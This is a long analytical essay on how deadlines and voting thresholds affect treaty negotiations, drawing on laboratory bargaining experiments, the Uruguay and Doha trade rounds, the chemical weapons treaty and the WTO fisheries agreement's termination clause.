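Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, reached the opposite conclusion. A final deadline ends the talks for both sides. If State A cannot sign after Friday, State B cannot get a deal with A after Friday either. Telling B about the deadline gives both states a reason to concede, whereas hiding it leaves B holding out while A makes all the concessions. People tend to miss this because they think about how the deadline hurts them and forget that it also hurts the other side.

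*Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, a follow-up by Gino and Moore, reported that negotiators gained from revealing a deadline whether their alternatives to a deal were strong or weak. This second result deserves less weight because Francesca Gino has faced allegations, which she denies, about data in some of her other papers. Those allegations led to Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators record who handled the data in their joint work. In 2024 Moore stated there that Gino had run the study the two published on this subject in 2008 and had collected and analysed its data.

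Understanding that a deadline binds both sides may not be enough to prevent failure. *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations* tested this by correcting people's one-sided view before they bargained under a tight deadline. The two sides' limits on the price they would accept moved closer together, but pairs failed to agree just as often, and those that did agree settled on similar prices.

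For treaties, the advice to announce a deadline holds only if the deadline ends the chance of a deal. If the other side expects a country's next government to offer the same terms or better, the current government gains nothing by announcing that its time is short. Many of the most important deadlines are already public, because legislatures publish the laws that grant and withdraw the authority to sign.

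### When delay brings out information

In the experiments so far, waiting mostly wastes time. Damiano and colleagues consider a case where it also helps the two sides learn which proposal is better. Two blocs, for example, might have rival inspection schemes, of which at most one works well. Each bloc knows whether its own scheme is good. Each would gain something extra, such as contracts for its companies, if the treaty used its own scheme, but would still prefer a good scheme from the other side to a bad one of its own. Neither can prove its claims, so both insist that their scheme is the good one. Every month of delay hurts both, and if the deadline passes without agreement, a coin toss decides between the schemes.

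A bloc with a good scheme never gives in, while a bloc with a bad one has to guess whether its rival's scheme is bad too. Because delay is harmful, the longer the rival holds out, the more likely it is that its scheme is good, and the readier the bloc with the bad scheme becomes to yield.

As the deadline gets close, concessions stop, because even a bloc with a bad scheme would now rather hold on until the end. Two things can happen at the last moment:

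- If the bloc has become fairly sure that its rival's scheme is good, it yields just before the deadline. Damiano and colleagues call this stalling. An extension does harm here, since the bloc would have yielded anyway and both sides pay for the extra waiting.
- If the bloc still thinks that its rival is probably bluffing, it never yields, and the coin toss may select the worse scheme. This is a deadlock. An extension helps here because it gives the bloc more time to change its mind.

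The best deadline therefore depends on how suspicious the two sides are at the start. If they trust each other enough, a bloc with a bad scheme yields at once and they need no time. If they are extremely suspicious, persuasion would take so long that they do better to toss the coin immediately. Between these extremes, the best deadline is the shortest one that still leads a bloc with a bad scheme to yield by the end.

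Some made-up numbers show what is at stake. Let a good scheme be worth 10 to each bloc and a bad one nothing, let the use of a bloc's own scheme add 4 for that bloc, and let each month of delay cost each bloc 1. A bloc with a bad scheme starts out 70% sure that its rival's scheme is bad as well. The model's formulas then give these average results for each bloc, after subtracting the cost of delay:

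| Deadline | Average result |
|---|---|
| None: talks continue until one side yields | 5.14 less 0.05, or 5.09 |
| About two and a third months (the best choice) | 5.14 |
| Half a month | 3.81 |
| Zero: toss the coin at once | 4.31 |

The half-month deadline is the worst of the four because it is too short to change either bloc's mind. Both wait for it to pass and then toss the coin anyway. Having no deadline is almost as good as having the best one, because a bloc with a bad scheme eventually gives in. With these numbers, a designer who doesn't know how suspicious the parties are would do better to allow too much time than too little. A higher monthly cost would shorten the best deadline, but it would not make a deadline that is too short any more useful.

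The model also assumes that both blocs can commit not to leave early or extend the talks. Governments find this hard, as the missed deadlines in the world trade talks show. If the blocs expect an extension, they have no reason to yield at the original date.

### Peace talks under time pressure

*Time to Agree* (Pinfari, 2011) compares 68 episodes of negotiation over territorial conflicts after the Cold War. It measures success mainly by how broad the resulting agreement was and how long it lasted. The article builds on Pinfari's 2010 thesis of the same name, which covers talks between 1990 and 2005 and distinguishes the natural deadlines that negotiators face from the artificial ones that mediators impose.

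Sixty-eight cases are too few for many statistical methods, especially when several causes may work together, so Pinfari used fuzzy-set analysis. In this method, the researcher gives each case a score between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a category. Talks with no deadline might score 1 for "low time pressure", talks with a vague target 0.6, and talks under an ultimatum 0. Each case also gets a score for "durable agreement". The researcher then checks whether cases that belong to "low time pressure" consistently belong to "durable agreement" as well.

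For example, suppose three sets of talks score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for low time pressure, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 for durability. The researcher takes the smaller score for each set of talks, which gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, or 1.5 in total. Dividing this by the total for low time pressure, 1.6, gives a consistency of about 0.94. A figure close to 1 means that where time pressure was low, the agreement was nearly always durable. It does not mean that low pressure caused the durability, or that no agreement lasts without low pressure. The method can also test combinations, such as low time pressure together with many disputed issues.

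Pinfari found that high time pressure was sometimes associated with broad agreements, but only low or no time pressure was associated with durable ones. The contrast was greatest when decision-making was complex and the parties disputed many issues at once. Judging a mediator's success on the day of signing may therefore make deadlines look better than they are.

The thesis examines four peace processes more closely. In Bougainville, an island that had rebelled against Papua New Guinea, New Zealand helped restart talks in the late 1990s and deliberately set no deadlines. The rebels were divided, and Pinfari argues that the lack of pressure there and in Senegal's Casamance region let rebel factions agree with one another before negotiating with the government. A deal with only one faction could easily have broken down.

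Pinfari also compares the 1995 talks at Dayton, which ended the war in Bosnia, with the Israeli-Palestinian summit at Camp David in 2000, which produced no agreement. In both, American mediators kept the parties in one place and applied extreme time pressure in the last days. Pinfari concludes that these tactics work only for breaking a limited deadlock and are a poor way to settle many connected disputes.

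Galbraith finds this research suggestive but points to other explanations. Skilled mediators may prefer patience, so their skill could explain the durable agreements. More time also lets negotiators deliberate more, whether or not haste closes their minds. Mediators may also impose deadlines mainly in the most dangerous conflicts, where any settlement would be fragile. Pinfari accounted for each conflict's intensity and any outside intervention, but this kind of comparison cannot rule out that last possibility.

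Peace settlements also fail differently from large treaties. A settlement collapses if the fighters go back to war, but when states adopt a treaty in haste, it more often fails because they do not ratify it or do little to carry it out. The finding about complexity probably applies to large treaties better than the finding about durability does, since it agrees with the laboratory evidence and most large treaties are complex.

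### Deadlines for lawmakers and regulators

Legislatures often set deadlines for government agencies, which gives researchers a larger record to study. Farber (2017), in *Racing the clock*, reviews deadlines in lawmaking, from agency rules to international negotiations, and finds that they often speed up decisions only modestly, perhaps sometimes not at all, and can lower their quality. When the penalty for missing a date is drastic, deadlines encourage brinkmanship, as each side bets that the other will give way first. Farber calls the case for deadlines uneasy, but thinks they could work better with better information sharing and ways to enforce the resulting deal.

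Research that Galbraith cites helps explain the loss of quality. Drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved right before its legal deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. Agencies also neglected work that had no deadline, even when it may have mattered more. In a study of the Environmental Protection Agency, deadlines generally led officials to fall back on routine, but helped bring about larger changes where the agency was already in turmoil.

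An unrealistic deadline can still be useful. Legal Planet's *Do Impossible Regulatory Deadlines Cause Faster Progress?* (2019) describes how the Clean Water Act gave the EPA less than a year to issue pollution rules for every American industry. The work took more than a decade. Congress also repeatedly postponed the deadlines in the Clean Air Act, and many areas still missed them. Yet pollution fell dramatically over the following decades.

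The dates may have contributed to this because companies that wanted more time had to ask Congress or the agency for it, and supporters of the law could demand further progress in return. Companies may also have taken the dates seriously at first and invested in cleaner equipment. However, California cut its carbon emissions on schedule under a series of ambitious but attainable targets, so progress does not require impossible dates. Legal Planet also warns that laws nobody can obey may lead people to treat other laws as mere aspirations.

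The American deadlines were useful because the Clean Water Act was already law, and companies had to ask to escape it. When a treaty conference misses its date, there is usually no treaty yet, so the states that never wanted one have what they want, and its supporters have to ask for more time. A deadline would put pressure on reluctant states only if missing it led to something they liked less, such as a vote or a treaty among the others.

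### Delegates who act under instructions

The Bilkent students kept whatever they won and answered to nobody, whereas a treaty delegate has instructions and a government that will examine every concession. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) tested whether such accountability changes the effect of time pressure, using a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Time pressure made people who negotiated for themselves less competitive and more likely to reach agreement, but it made people who negotiated on behalf of others more competitive and less likely to reach one.

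This is probably the most relevant laboratory result for treaties, because the same pressure had opposite effects depending on whom the negotiator represented. One likely reason is that delegates can blame the other side for a failure but have to defend a concession themselves. However, this is only one experiment, and its participants had no ministers to ask for new instructions.

Delegates who must telephone their governments for approval can run out of time to accept a good offer. Suppose a delegate has authority to accept a 30% cut in emissions, and at 11 p.m. another state offers to pay part of the cost if the delegate accepts 35%. Both governments might welcome this deal, but three ministries must approve it and the conference closes at midnight, so the delegate has to refuse or exceed their instructions. The useful time for making new offers therefore ends well before the deadline,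 because governments need time to consider them.

Like the rebel factions in Bougainville, states that negotiate jointly as a regional bloc need time to agree among themselves. They have to settle their differences before they can answer a new proposal, so a short deadline might leave them with no common position except their opening one.

But deadlines can help governments in a way that these experiments do not measure. Students in a laboratory are already paying attention to the negotiation, while a finance minister has many other things to do and may leave a delegate with outdated instructions for years. An approaching date can get the minister to look at the treaty and decide what the government would really accept. If only the diplomats feel the deadline, it puts pressure on people who cannot make that decision. President Bush's call for a target date in the chemical weapons talks may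 have worked partly by getting this kind of attention, since he could change a delegation's instructions.

Galbraith suggests that, if the psychological research applies to diplomats, they should avoid setting a final date early in complex talks, even if this leaves them with a shorter deadline later. In the meantime, they could set dates for smaller pieces of work. In an experiment Galbraith describes, proofreaders had three weeks to correct three texts. Those with a deadline each week found the most errors, those who set their own dates came second, and those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest. Dates for drafts, technical reports and written comments could keep treaty talks moving in the same way. These dates are less likely to produce concessions, since the proofreaders did not have to agree with one another.

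## How to set a deadline that holds: lessons from world trade talks

From 1948 to 1994, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set the main rules of world trade, and its members updated them in long "rounds" of negotiation. They opened the Uruguay Round in 1986 and planned to finish it in December 1990, but closed it three years late, on 15 December 1993. That round created the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members opened the Doha Round in 2001 and missed every deadline they set for finishing it.

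In both rounds, members decided by consensus and treated the results as a package deal, and many of the same governments fought over farm subsidies. But the rounds' deadlines differed in who set them, what would lapse if they were missed, how easily negotiators could extend them, and how much work had been done beforehand.

### Who sets the date

The closing date of the Uruguay Round came from the US Congress. Under a procedure called fast track, Congress promised to vote yes or no on a trade agreement, without amending it, if the president concluded it within a fixed period. Without that promise, Congress could have rewritten the terms after other governments had negotiated them. *Public Law 103-49* (1993) renewed this authority for the round in July 1993. President Clinton had to notify Congress by 15 December that he intended to sign, and then sign by mid-April. *US FAST TRACK DEADLINE*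 (Raghavan, 1993) reported that the GATT committee running the talks chose its own closing date to match.

The deadline was less fixed than it looked. Congress had let the authority continue after the failure of 1990, then renewed it in 1993. American negotiators were telling their partners that they needed every agreement and tariff schedule by 15 December, but six days before that date SUNS (1993), a trade bulletin, reported that delegations were finding more flexibility. A government that wanted more time would still have had to rely on Congress, and the House had only narrowly approved the North American trade agreement a month earlier, by 234 votes to 200. The deadline could work even though it was movable, because the negotiators in Geneva who might have wanted to move it could not do so themselves.

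In the Doha Round, ministers usually set the deadlines they had to meet. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, later added some, but they had no more power than the ministers to impose consequences when a deadline passed.

| Date | What members hoped to finish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Formulas for cutting farm tariffs and subsidies | Missed |
| September 2003 | Midway decisions, at a conference in Cancún | Talks collapsed |
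| 1 January 2005 | The whole round | Missed |
| April 2006 | Formulas for farm and industrial goods | Missed; talks suspended in July |
| End of 2006 | The whole round | Missed |
| Mid-2007 | A deal before the US president's negotiating authority ran out | Missed |
| July 2008 | The formulas again | Ministers gave up after nine days |
| End of 2008 | The formulas again | Missed |
| End of 2010 | The whole round | Missed |
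| End of 2011 | The whole round | Ministers admitted an impasse |

### What lapses when the date passes

When the Doha negotiators missed a date, the rules of 1994 stayed in force, so a government that was content with them lost nothing.

In 1993 a missed deadline would have hurt nearly everyone who wanted better access to the American market. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), a study of bargaining under GATT and the WTO, describes how the United States and the European Community also made refusing the result harmful for any single country. They joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their obligations under it to any country that stayed behind. A developing country that disliked the new rules on patents or services could not reject them and keep its old guarantees of access to the two largest markets.

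Suppose the old GATT is worth 50 to such a country and the new package is worth 45. If the country can keep the old treaty, it refuses the new one. If the two largest markets withdraw from the old treaty and that cuts its value to 20, the country accepts the new package, although it ends up worse off than before the round. It raises no objection, so the package still passes by consensus.

Steinberg argues that this is how consensus generally worked in the trade talks. Weaker states could block proposals and shape the agenda early on, but powerful states used their market size to close the rounds. Every member officially had the same veto, but some stood to lose far more than others by using it. This tactic helped finish the Uruguay Round on time and with wide participation, but the consensus is poor evidence that every member gained. The tactic may also have made the next round harder, since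 many developing countries came to Doha believing they had accepted a bad bargain in 1994.

The threat of a much smaller loss can be enough when only one legislature has to act by the deadline. American supporters of the chemical weapons treaty used its entry into force on 29 April 1997 as a deadline for Senate approval, although the consequences of being late were modest. Galbraith notes that the date fell near the start of a legislative session, when senators had time for the treaty. The Clinton administration collected endorsements from leading Republicans and made side deals with the party's Senate leaders. Fourteen countries, including the United States, ratified in the week before the treaty took effect. The American supporters needed two-thirds of one chamber, whereas a WTO deadline has to sway every member that might object.

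### When extensions become routine

Suppose a state can accept a deal worth 40 today. If it refuses, it expects to get 50 if the others extend the talks and nothing if the talks end. Refusing makes sense only if the state thinks the chance of an extension is above 80%. Before any deadline has been missed, it might put that chance at 60%. Refusing would then be worth 30 on average, so it accepts. After several extensions it might put the chance at 95%, which makes refusing worth 47.5, so it refuses. The deadline no longer affects its choice, even though the deal and the state's interests haven't changed.

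The package deal gave governments in the Doha Round more reason to delay. A government that offered to open its banking market in 2003 could get nothing in return until others settled the farm dispute, so it was safer to wait. Because members decided by consensus, the governments that were ready to finish could not outvote the rest.

A deadline that members have extended many times can still take effect. In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software. The promise was temporary, and members renewed it about every two years, according to CAMEPI (2026), a Cameroonian research institute. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, they failed to agree on another renewal. Sixty-six countries then pledged to keep the ban on duties among themselves. The repeated extensions may have encouraged members to assume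 that somebody would give way again.

### Had the members simply grown too far apart?

A rival view is that no deadline or voting rule could have saved the Doha Round. By the mid-2000s China, India and Brazil were major traders, and the United States wanted them to open their markets to industrial goods. The three countries considered Doha a round for developing countries and expected rich countries to cut farm subsidies first. The talks broke down in July 2008, largely over how far developing countries could raise farm tariffs when imports surged. India and the United States both had powerful farm interests at home on this issue.

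The lapse of American negotiating authority in mid-2007 supports this view. Congress had set much the same kind of deadline as in 1993, but this one produced no deal. The test isn't perfect, because governments may have expected Congress to renew the authority if a good agreement came within reach. Still, the failure is evidence against the idea that a hard deadline was all the talks lacked.

The same members did reach smaller agreements by consensus. They agreed on simpler customs procedures in 2013, an end to farm export subsidies in 2015 and limits on some fishing subsidies in 2022. They managed this partly because they had stopped waiting for the whole package. Even then, keeping one subject separate from the others was hard. Members had promised to adopt the legal text of the customs agreement by 31 July 2014, but India blocked it until November to get assurances about its public food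 stocks.

Members probably never completed the full Doha package because their interests diverged, but the procedure helps explain why they took twelve years to salvage any part of it. The drawback of separating the easier subjects was that members could no longer exchange concessions on them for movement on farm subsidies.

### How much to settle first

The Uruguay Round allows a more direct comparison because it had two closing dates. American fast-track authority was also running out when ministers met in Brussels in December 1990, yet the meeting failed. The ministers had no agreed text on agriculture to work from, and when the European Community would not offer deeper cuts in farm support, Latin American exporters refused to continue with the other subjects.

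Over the next three years, the head of GATT proposed a complete draft agreement, the European Community reformed its farm policy, and the Americans and Europeans settled most of their farm dispute. By late 1993, negotiators had a full text and fairly few remaining disagreements. This fits the laboratory finding that time pressure is more dangerous when the parties are far apart.

Peter Sutherland, who by then led GATT, also set an earlier deadline for the legal texts. He told delegates on 26 November that the texts had to close by 13 December, so that governments could hear about any last changes before the final meeting on the 15th (Raghavan, 1993, *DFA TEXTS TO BE CLOSED ON 13 DECEMBER*). Talks on tariffs and other market access could continue after that. After the final meeting, governments had four months to prepare for the signing in Marrakesh in April 1994.

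Negotiators met the date partly by leaving things out. In October, Clinton (1993) had insisted in *Statement on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* that any deal include films and television. *SHIFTING TARGETS FOR A FINAL DEADLINE* (Raghavan, 1993) reported that on 14 December the Americans and Europeans announced they would leave both out of the services agreement. Negotiators also scaled back plans for banking. SUNS (1993) reported that Egypt withdrew its offer to open financial services, while India and Brazil made theirs depend on a change in the American position. The United States had wanted a broad opening of these markets, but the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the Americans settled for a timetable. France also won a gentler schedule for cutting subsidised farm exports.

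The gains were much larger. *The Uruguay Round of Trade Negotiations*, an overview from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports that 117 countries reached consensus on a Final Act of more than 26,000 pages. The agreement cut industrial tariffs by more than a third on average, began to open farm trade and created the WTO. Most of this had taken years to prepare. If the Americans had held out for films, they would have risked all of it for one industry, because Congress might have refused more time. The deadline seems to have forced a sensible choice, at least for the governments with enough power to choose what to drop.

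The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty also did most of their work before anyone set a date. In the 1970s the parties to the biological weapons treaty had promised to keep negotiating in good faith about chemical weapons. In the later 1980s the UN General Assembly began asking for a treaty "at the earliest possible date", but it set no deadline. When President Bush called for a target date in 1991, he recommended that the conference stay in continuous session if necessary to meet it. He also dropped the American demands to keep 2% of the US stockpile until every state with chemical weapons had joined and to keep the right to retaliate with such weapons.

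The conference worked by consensus, which shows that a soft deadline can succeed even when any state can object. But its negotiators were working on one subject from a long draft, and a major power had just changed its position. The Doha negotiators had many subjects and kept setting deadlines for the formulas on which everything else depended.

For a deadline to hold, people with the authority to decide also need to be present when it arrives. Cameroon, which hosted the conference in Yaoundé, later told WTO members in a paper that most ministers leave these conferences after about two days, before the decisions begin. The paper, quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), found the same pattern in 2017, 2022 and 2024. In Yaoundé, most of the ministers who could have changed their delegations' instructions had gone home before time ran out, although the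 minister chairing the conference attributed its failure to a lack of time.

### Deadlines inside the treaty

Once a treaty is in force, its own deadlines can keep governments working. The chemical weapons treaty required members to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five and 45% within seven, leaving 55% for the last three years of a ten-year schedule. Galbraith doubts that such a slow start was wise. In one laboratory experiment, groups solved anagrams in three periods of different lengths. Groups that began with a five-minute period and ended with a twenty-minute one solved substantially more than groups that had the same periods in reverse order. The first deadline seems to have set a pace that people then kept.

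Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and received a much tighter schedule, with the first removals due within weeks. It missed the early dates, but by late August 2014 the world's chemical weapons inspectorate reported that 94% of Syria's declared stockpile had been destroyed. Galbraith thinks the ambitious dates helped, partly because each one drew attention to how far behind Syria was. But Syria also faced the threat of American air strikes, and it apparently kept using chlorine as a weapon.

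The WTO's fisheries agreement contains a more drastic deadline, because the whole treaty can end on that date. Governments spend about $35 billion a year supporting their fishing industries. More than $22 billion of this is harmful, according to a 2019 estimate cited in Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026). In 2015, UN members set a 2020 target for ending the worst of these subsidies. WTO members missed it, and the pandemic delayed the conference at which they hoped to finish.

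In June 2022, WTO members adopted a partial agreement that bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing depleted stocks without a plan to rebuild them, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. It leaves out the broader subsidies, such as those for fuel and new boats, that let fleets grow too large. To keep pressure on themselves, members included Article 12 in the WTO's *Protocol Amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2022). The agreement ends immediately if members do not adopt "comprehensive disciplines" within four years of its entry into force, "unless otherwise decided by the General Council", the body in which all members meet between ministerial conferences.

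The agreement needed ratification by two-thirds of the members. It reached that number on 15 September 2025, when Brazil, Kenya, Tonga and Vietnam joined, according to PBS's *WTO global agreement aimed at reducing overfishing takes effect*. The four years began only when the agreement entered into force that day, so slow ratification pushed the deadline back to 15 September 2029, more than seven years after adoption.

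### Will the fisheries clause work?

Article 12's deadline is hard in one important respect, because the General Council decides by consensus in practice and a single member could block an extension. Consensus, which normally protects existing rules, could therefore help end them. The failure to renew the ban on digital customs duties shows that members may let rules lapse.

However, the penalty of losing the 2022 rules would fall mainly on the governments that value them, since those that never ratified would lose very little. According to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026), 42 members, with almost a fifth of the world's sea catch, were still outside the agreement in November 2026. They include Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation, which argues that the follow-up talks violate the Law of the Sea. A reluctant member could use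 the approaching date to demand weaker rules, since the agreement's supporters have more to lose.

Many members would lose even less if the agreement ended. Developing countries have a two-year exemption from legal challenges over most subsidies for fishing in their own waters, so the main bans will have had full force for them for only two years by the time the agreement might end. The first general review of how the agreement works is due by September 2030, a year after that possible end date. The text also doesn't define "comprehensive", so members could adopt minimal rules in 2029, declare them comprehensive and keep the treaty in force.

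South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), a critical paper from a research organisation of developing countries, calls the termination clause unprecedented and says the agreement leaves major subsidisers a lot of flexibility. A better-targeted clause might have imposed a fixed cut in fuel subsidies in 2029 unless members agreed on something else, so that the heavy subsidisers would have been the ones seeking a deal. But any of them could have blocked that clause in 2022. When decisions require consensus, the states that a deadline is meant to pressure can also weaken its terms.

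Article 12 may still have helped members reach the partial deal, although it doesn't make a second agreement more likely. A government that cared mostly about the subsidies left out of that deal could accept the 2022 text knowing that others could not simply keep it and abandon the rest.

So far the clause has produced little progress. Members failed to complete the second set of rules at a conference in Abu Dhabi in early 2024 and again that summer, and in mid-2025 they paused the talks for about a year. SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies* reports that India and Indonesia want protection for small-scale fishers, while the United States has new priorities under President Trump. Ministers meeting in Yaoundé gave themselves until their next conference, in 2028, to make recommendations. The autumn 2026 meetings were for brainstorming,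 and Leslie Ramsammy, who chairs the talks, hopes to begin negotiating a text early in 2027.

This could be the usual deadline effect, and concessions may still come. But the 2028 conference is probably the last regular one before the September 2029 deadline, and the members whose concessions are most needed have the least reason to worry about missing it.

### Efforts to change the consensus rule

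The WTO's founding agreement allows votes when members cannot reach consensus, but members avoid using them. In Yaoundé, 165 of the 166 members supported adding an agreement on investment to the WTO's rules. According to Geneva Watch (2026), a farm-trade newsletter, only India opposed it. The agreement would have bound only the 129 members that had chosen to take part, but they still needed India's consent to add it.

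WTO members are now discussing reform of their decision-making. In October 2026 they considered proposals from China, India and the United Kingdom on flexibility for members with different capacities and on agreements among only some members (WTO, 2026). Any change would need consensus in practice, so members that value their veto can keep it. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found plenty of ideas but poor prospects of agreement, and noted that members were still debating how to hold the discussion. The members are aiming for some kind of outcome at the 2028 conference.

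The other talks are no further along. On 30 November, WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala told members that no negotiating area had returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). Trade β Blog's *Pessimism reigns as WTO members struggle to kick-start farm talks* (2026) reports that some farm negotiators still appeal to mandates from earlier rounds of talks.

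### Signs that a deadline is failing

A single extension is weak evidence of failure, since the Uruguay Round needed several extra years and still ended in an agreement. An extension is more worrying when nobody has to give anything in return. The American government had to go back to Congress for more time and explain how it would use it. In Yaoundé, ministers simply gave themselves two more years on fisheries, which Hopewell, quoted by Mongabay, described as "kicking the can down the road".

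Negotiators sometimes stop the clock, meaning they keep talking past the deadline and pretend it hasn't arrived. European ministers did this at midnight on 31 December 1961 and reached a farm agreement two weeks later. The WTO's 2022 conference also ran past its closing day and produced the fisheries agreement. A short overrun can be harmless when governments are still making new offers. If they are only repeating old positions, stopping the clock just delays announcing that they have failed.

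Another clue is which disagreements remain in the draft. Delegates put square brackets around wording they have not agreed, and a chair may report progress by counting how many brackets have gone. The count can mislead because delegates tend to settle minor disagreements first. Deleting fifty brackets means little if the central obligations are still bracketed a month before the deadline. In 2024 an observer quoted in SeafoodSource's *WTO negotiators looking for summer deal on subsidies before August break* saw few issues left in the fisheries text, but one was how long developing countries would have before the rules applied, and India wanted 25 years.

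Postponing issues can save an agreement or leave it with little substance. After the Uruguay Round, governments kept negotiating on several services, each with a new deadline. They reached agreements on telecommunications and banking in 1997. The shipping talks had a June 1996 deadline, but the United States made no offer, and the talks stopped without a deal.

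## How large a majority to require

In Yaoundé, one of the WTO's 166 members kept an agreement on investment out of the organisation's rules. The other 165 could have added it under either a two-thirds rule or a 95% rule. The choice between such thresholds depends on how much protection an outvoted state should have and how much delay the others should accept to provide it.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule for a group without knowing which side of its future disputes he or she will be on. This person has to weigh two costs:

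- External costs are the harm from decisions that the group takes against the person's wishes. They are highest if any one member can decide for everybody, and fall to zero under unanimity.
- Decision costs are the time and effort spent on reaching agreement. They rise with the number of votes required, because more members can hold out for a better deal.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total. Some made-up numbers show how it depends on what is at stake:

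| Votes required | Harm from being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if the harm doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 40 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Two-thirds | 20 | 15 | 35 | 55 |
| Four-fifths | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| All | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Two-thirds is the best rule here, but four-fifths would be best if the harm doubled. An organisation may therefore have good reason to require a larger majority for decisions about its members' security than for decisions about its meeting dates.

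If bargaining were free, unanimity would always be the best rule, as Miller and Vanberg explain in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*. Suppose seven states would gain 10 each from a treaty and three others would lose 5 each. The seven could pay the three 6 each, and all ten would be better off. But under unanimity each of the three can block the treaty, so it may refuse 6 and ask for 15. Buchanan and Tullock thought that the costs of such bargaining "might approach infinity in groups of substantial size" (quoted in Hoffer and Niederjohn, *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, 2025).

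Outvoted states can decline to ratify a treaty, so losing a vote usually harms them less than an unwelcome law harms a citizen. This favors a low threshold. However, Buchanan and Tullock were considering a group whose decisions bind all its members, so they did not have to count what a group loses when outvoted members stay out.

### How fast the vetoes add up

Suppose 190 states are negotiating, and each is 99% likely to consent to the final text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them consent is only about 15% (0.99^190). If the rules let a text pass with up to five objections, the chance that it passes rises to almost 99%. Under a two-thirds rule, the text would pass more than 99% of the time even if each state were only 75% likely to consent.

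Governments do not decide independently. They negotiate in blocs and watch what their allies do, and drafters keep changing the text to satisfy objectors. If the 190 states acted as ten blocs, each 99% likely to consent, all ten would consent about 90% of the time.

The same assumption can also make unanimity look too easy. If 188 states are certain to agree and two are certain to object, the average chance of consent is about 99%, but a unanimous vote is impossible. The calculation also assumes that having a veto doesn't change how likely a state is to consent. Buchanan and Tullock expected a veto to make people harder to satisfy. It could also have the opposite effect, since a person may not want to be the one who blocks the deal.

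### What people do with a veto

Miller and Vanberg tested this with 48 students at Oxford. In each of fifteen paid periods, a computer formed random groups of three to divide £20. All three members proposed a division and voted on every proposal, and the computer then picked one proposal to count. If that proposal had failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority rule, where two votes were enough, and half under unanimity.

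In theory, a selfish player should accept about 30% of the money, because only 90% will be left in the next round and each player can expect a third of that on average. Under majority rule, a proposer needs just one other vote, so they should offer 30% to one player and nothing to the other.

| | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| First-round proposals that passed | 87% | 70% |
| Offers of about 30% that individuals rejected | 48% | 64% |
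| Lower offers that individuals rejected | 92% | 100% |

Three yes votes are harder to get than two, which explains part of the gap in the first row. But the students also rejected low offers more often when they had a veto, though they accepted about 90% of offers above 31% under either rule.

Miller and Vanberg think that students under majority rule accepted poor offers because they feared getting nothing in the next round. This fear was realistic. In the first period, about half of the proposals under majority rule were equal splits and only one in five gave somebody nothing, but in the last ten periods, more than three in four gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each member at least 30%.

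The extra delay under unanimity cost little by comparison. A failed first round cost a group £2, so these failures cost an average of 26p per group under majority rule and 60p under unanimity. The difference was about 11p per person, whereas a member who got nothing missed an equal share of nearly £7. Somebody who cared only about average earnings would still choose majority rule, because the other two members gain what the third loses. But a person afraid of getting nothing might gladly pay 11p for a veto, and many governments probably feel the same way about their security. The result would be different if each failed round destroyed half of the money.

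Giving only one member a veto has a different effect. In an experiment by Kagel and others that Miller and Vanberg describe, one player in each group of three could block any decision. That player received a larger share, and the groups took longer to agree.

### When it pays to wait

Miller and Vanberg's groups could only lose by waiting, but waiting can also improve a treaty, for example if inspectors get better instruments. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2023) studied this situation with 288 students in San Diego. Groups of three started with $24 to divide and could send each other messages. Each time they failed to agree, the game had a 20% chance of ending and leaving them with nothing. Otherwise, the next round was equally likely to offer $24 again or a larger sum, which was $48 in some groups and $96 in others.

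A group that holds out for the $48 can expect about $32 on average, allowing for the risk that the game ends first, so waiting is better for the group than settling for $24. But under majority rule, one member can offer another $12, half of the $24, and the third member nothing. The second member gains by accepting, since a third of the $32 is only about $10.67. The group then gives up about $8 on average. Unanimity prevents this because two members can't make a deal that leaves out the third.

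The students behaved roughly as this reasoning suggests. When the money could double, groups passed up the small sum 80% of the time under unanimity and 54% under majority rule. When it could quadruple, the figures were 95% and 73%. In that case even a selfish member of a majority should have waited, so the early deals were mistakes, which Agranov and colleagues attribute largely to risk aversion.

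An earlier version of the paper, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2020), reported that when the money could quadruple, groups shared out an average of $56.25 under unanimity and $47.13 under majority rule. When it could only double, the averages were almost the same, at $26.13 and $26.50. Waiting could gain them less in that case, and more of the games under unanimity ended before the large sum arrived. The paper also showed that a lone holdout can be useful. When the money could quadruple, 77% of the small-sum proposals that failed under unanimity failed because of a single vote. Once the large sum appeared, groups under both rules almost always took it.

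These results support unanimity only if the holdouts want an eventual deal. All three students gained if the money grew, but a state that profits from having no treaty would veto a deal in every round.

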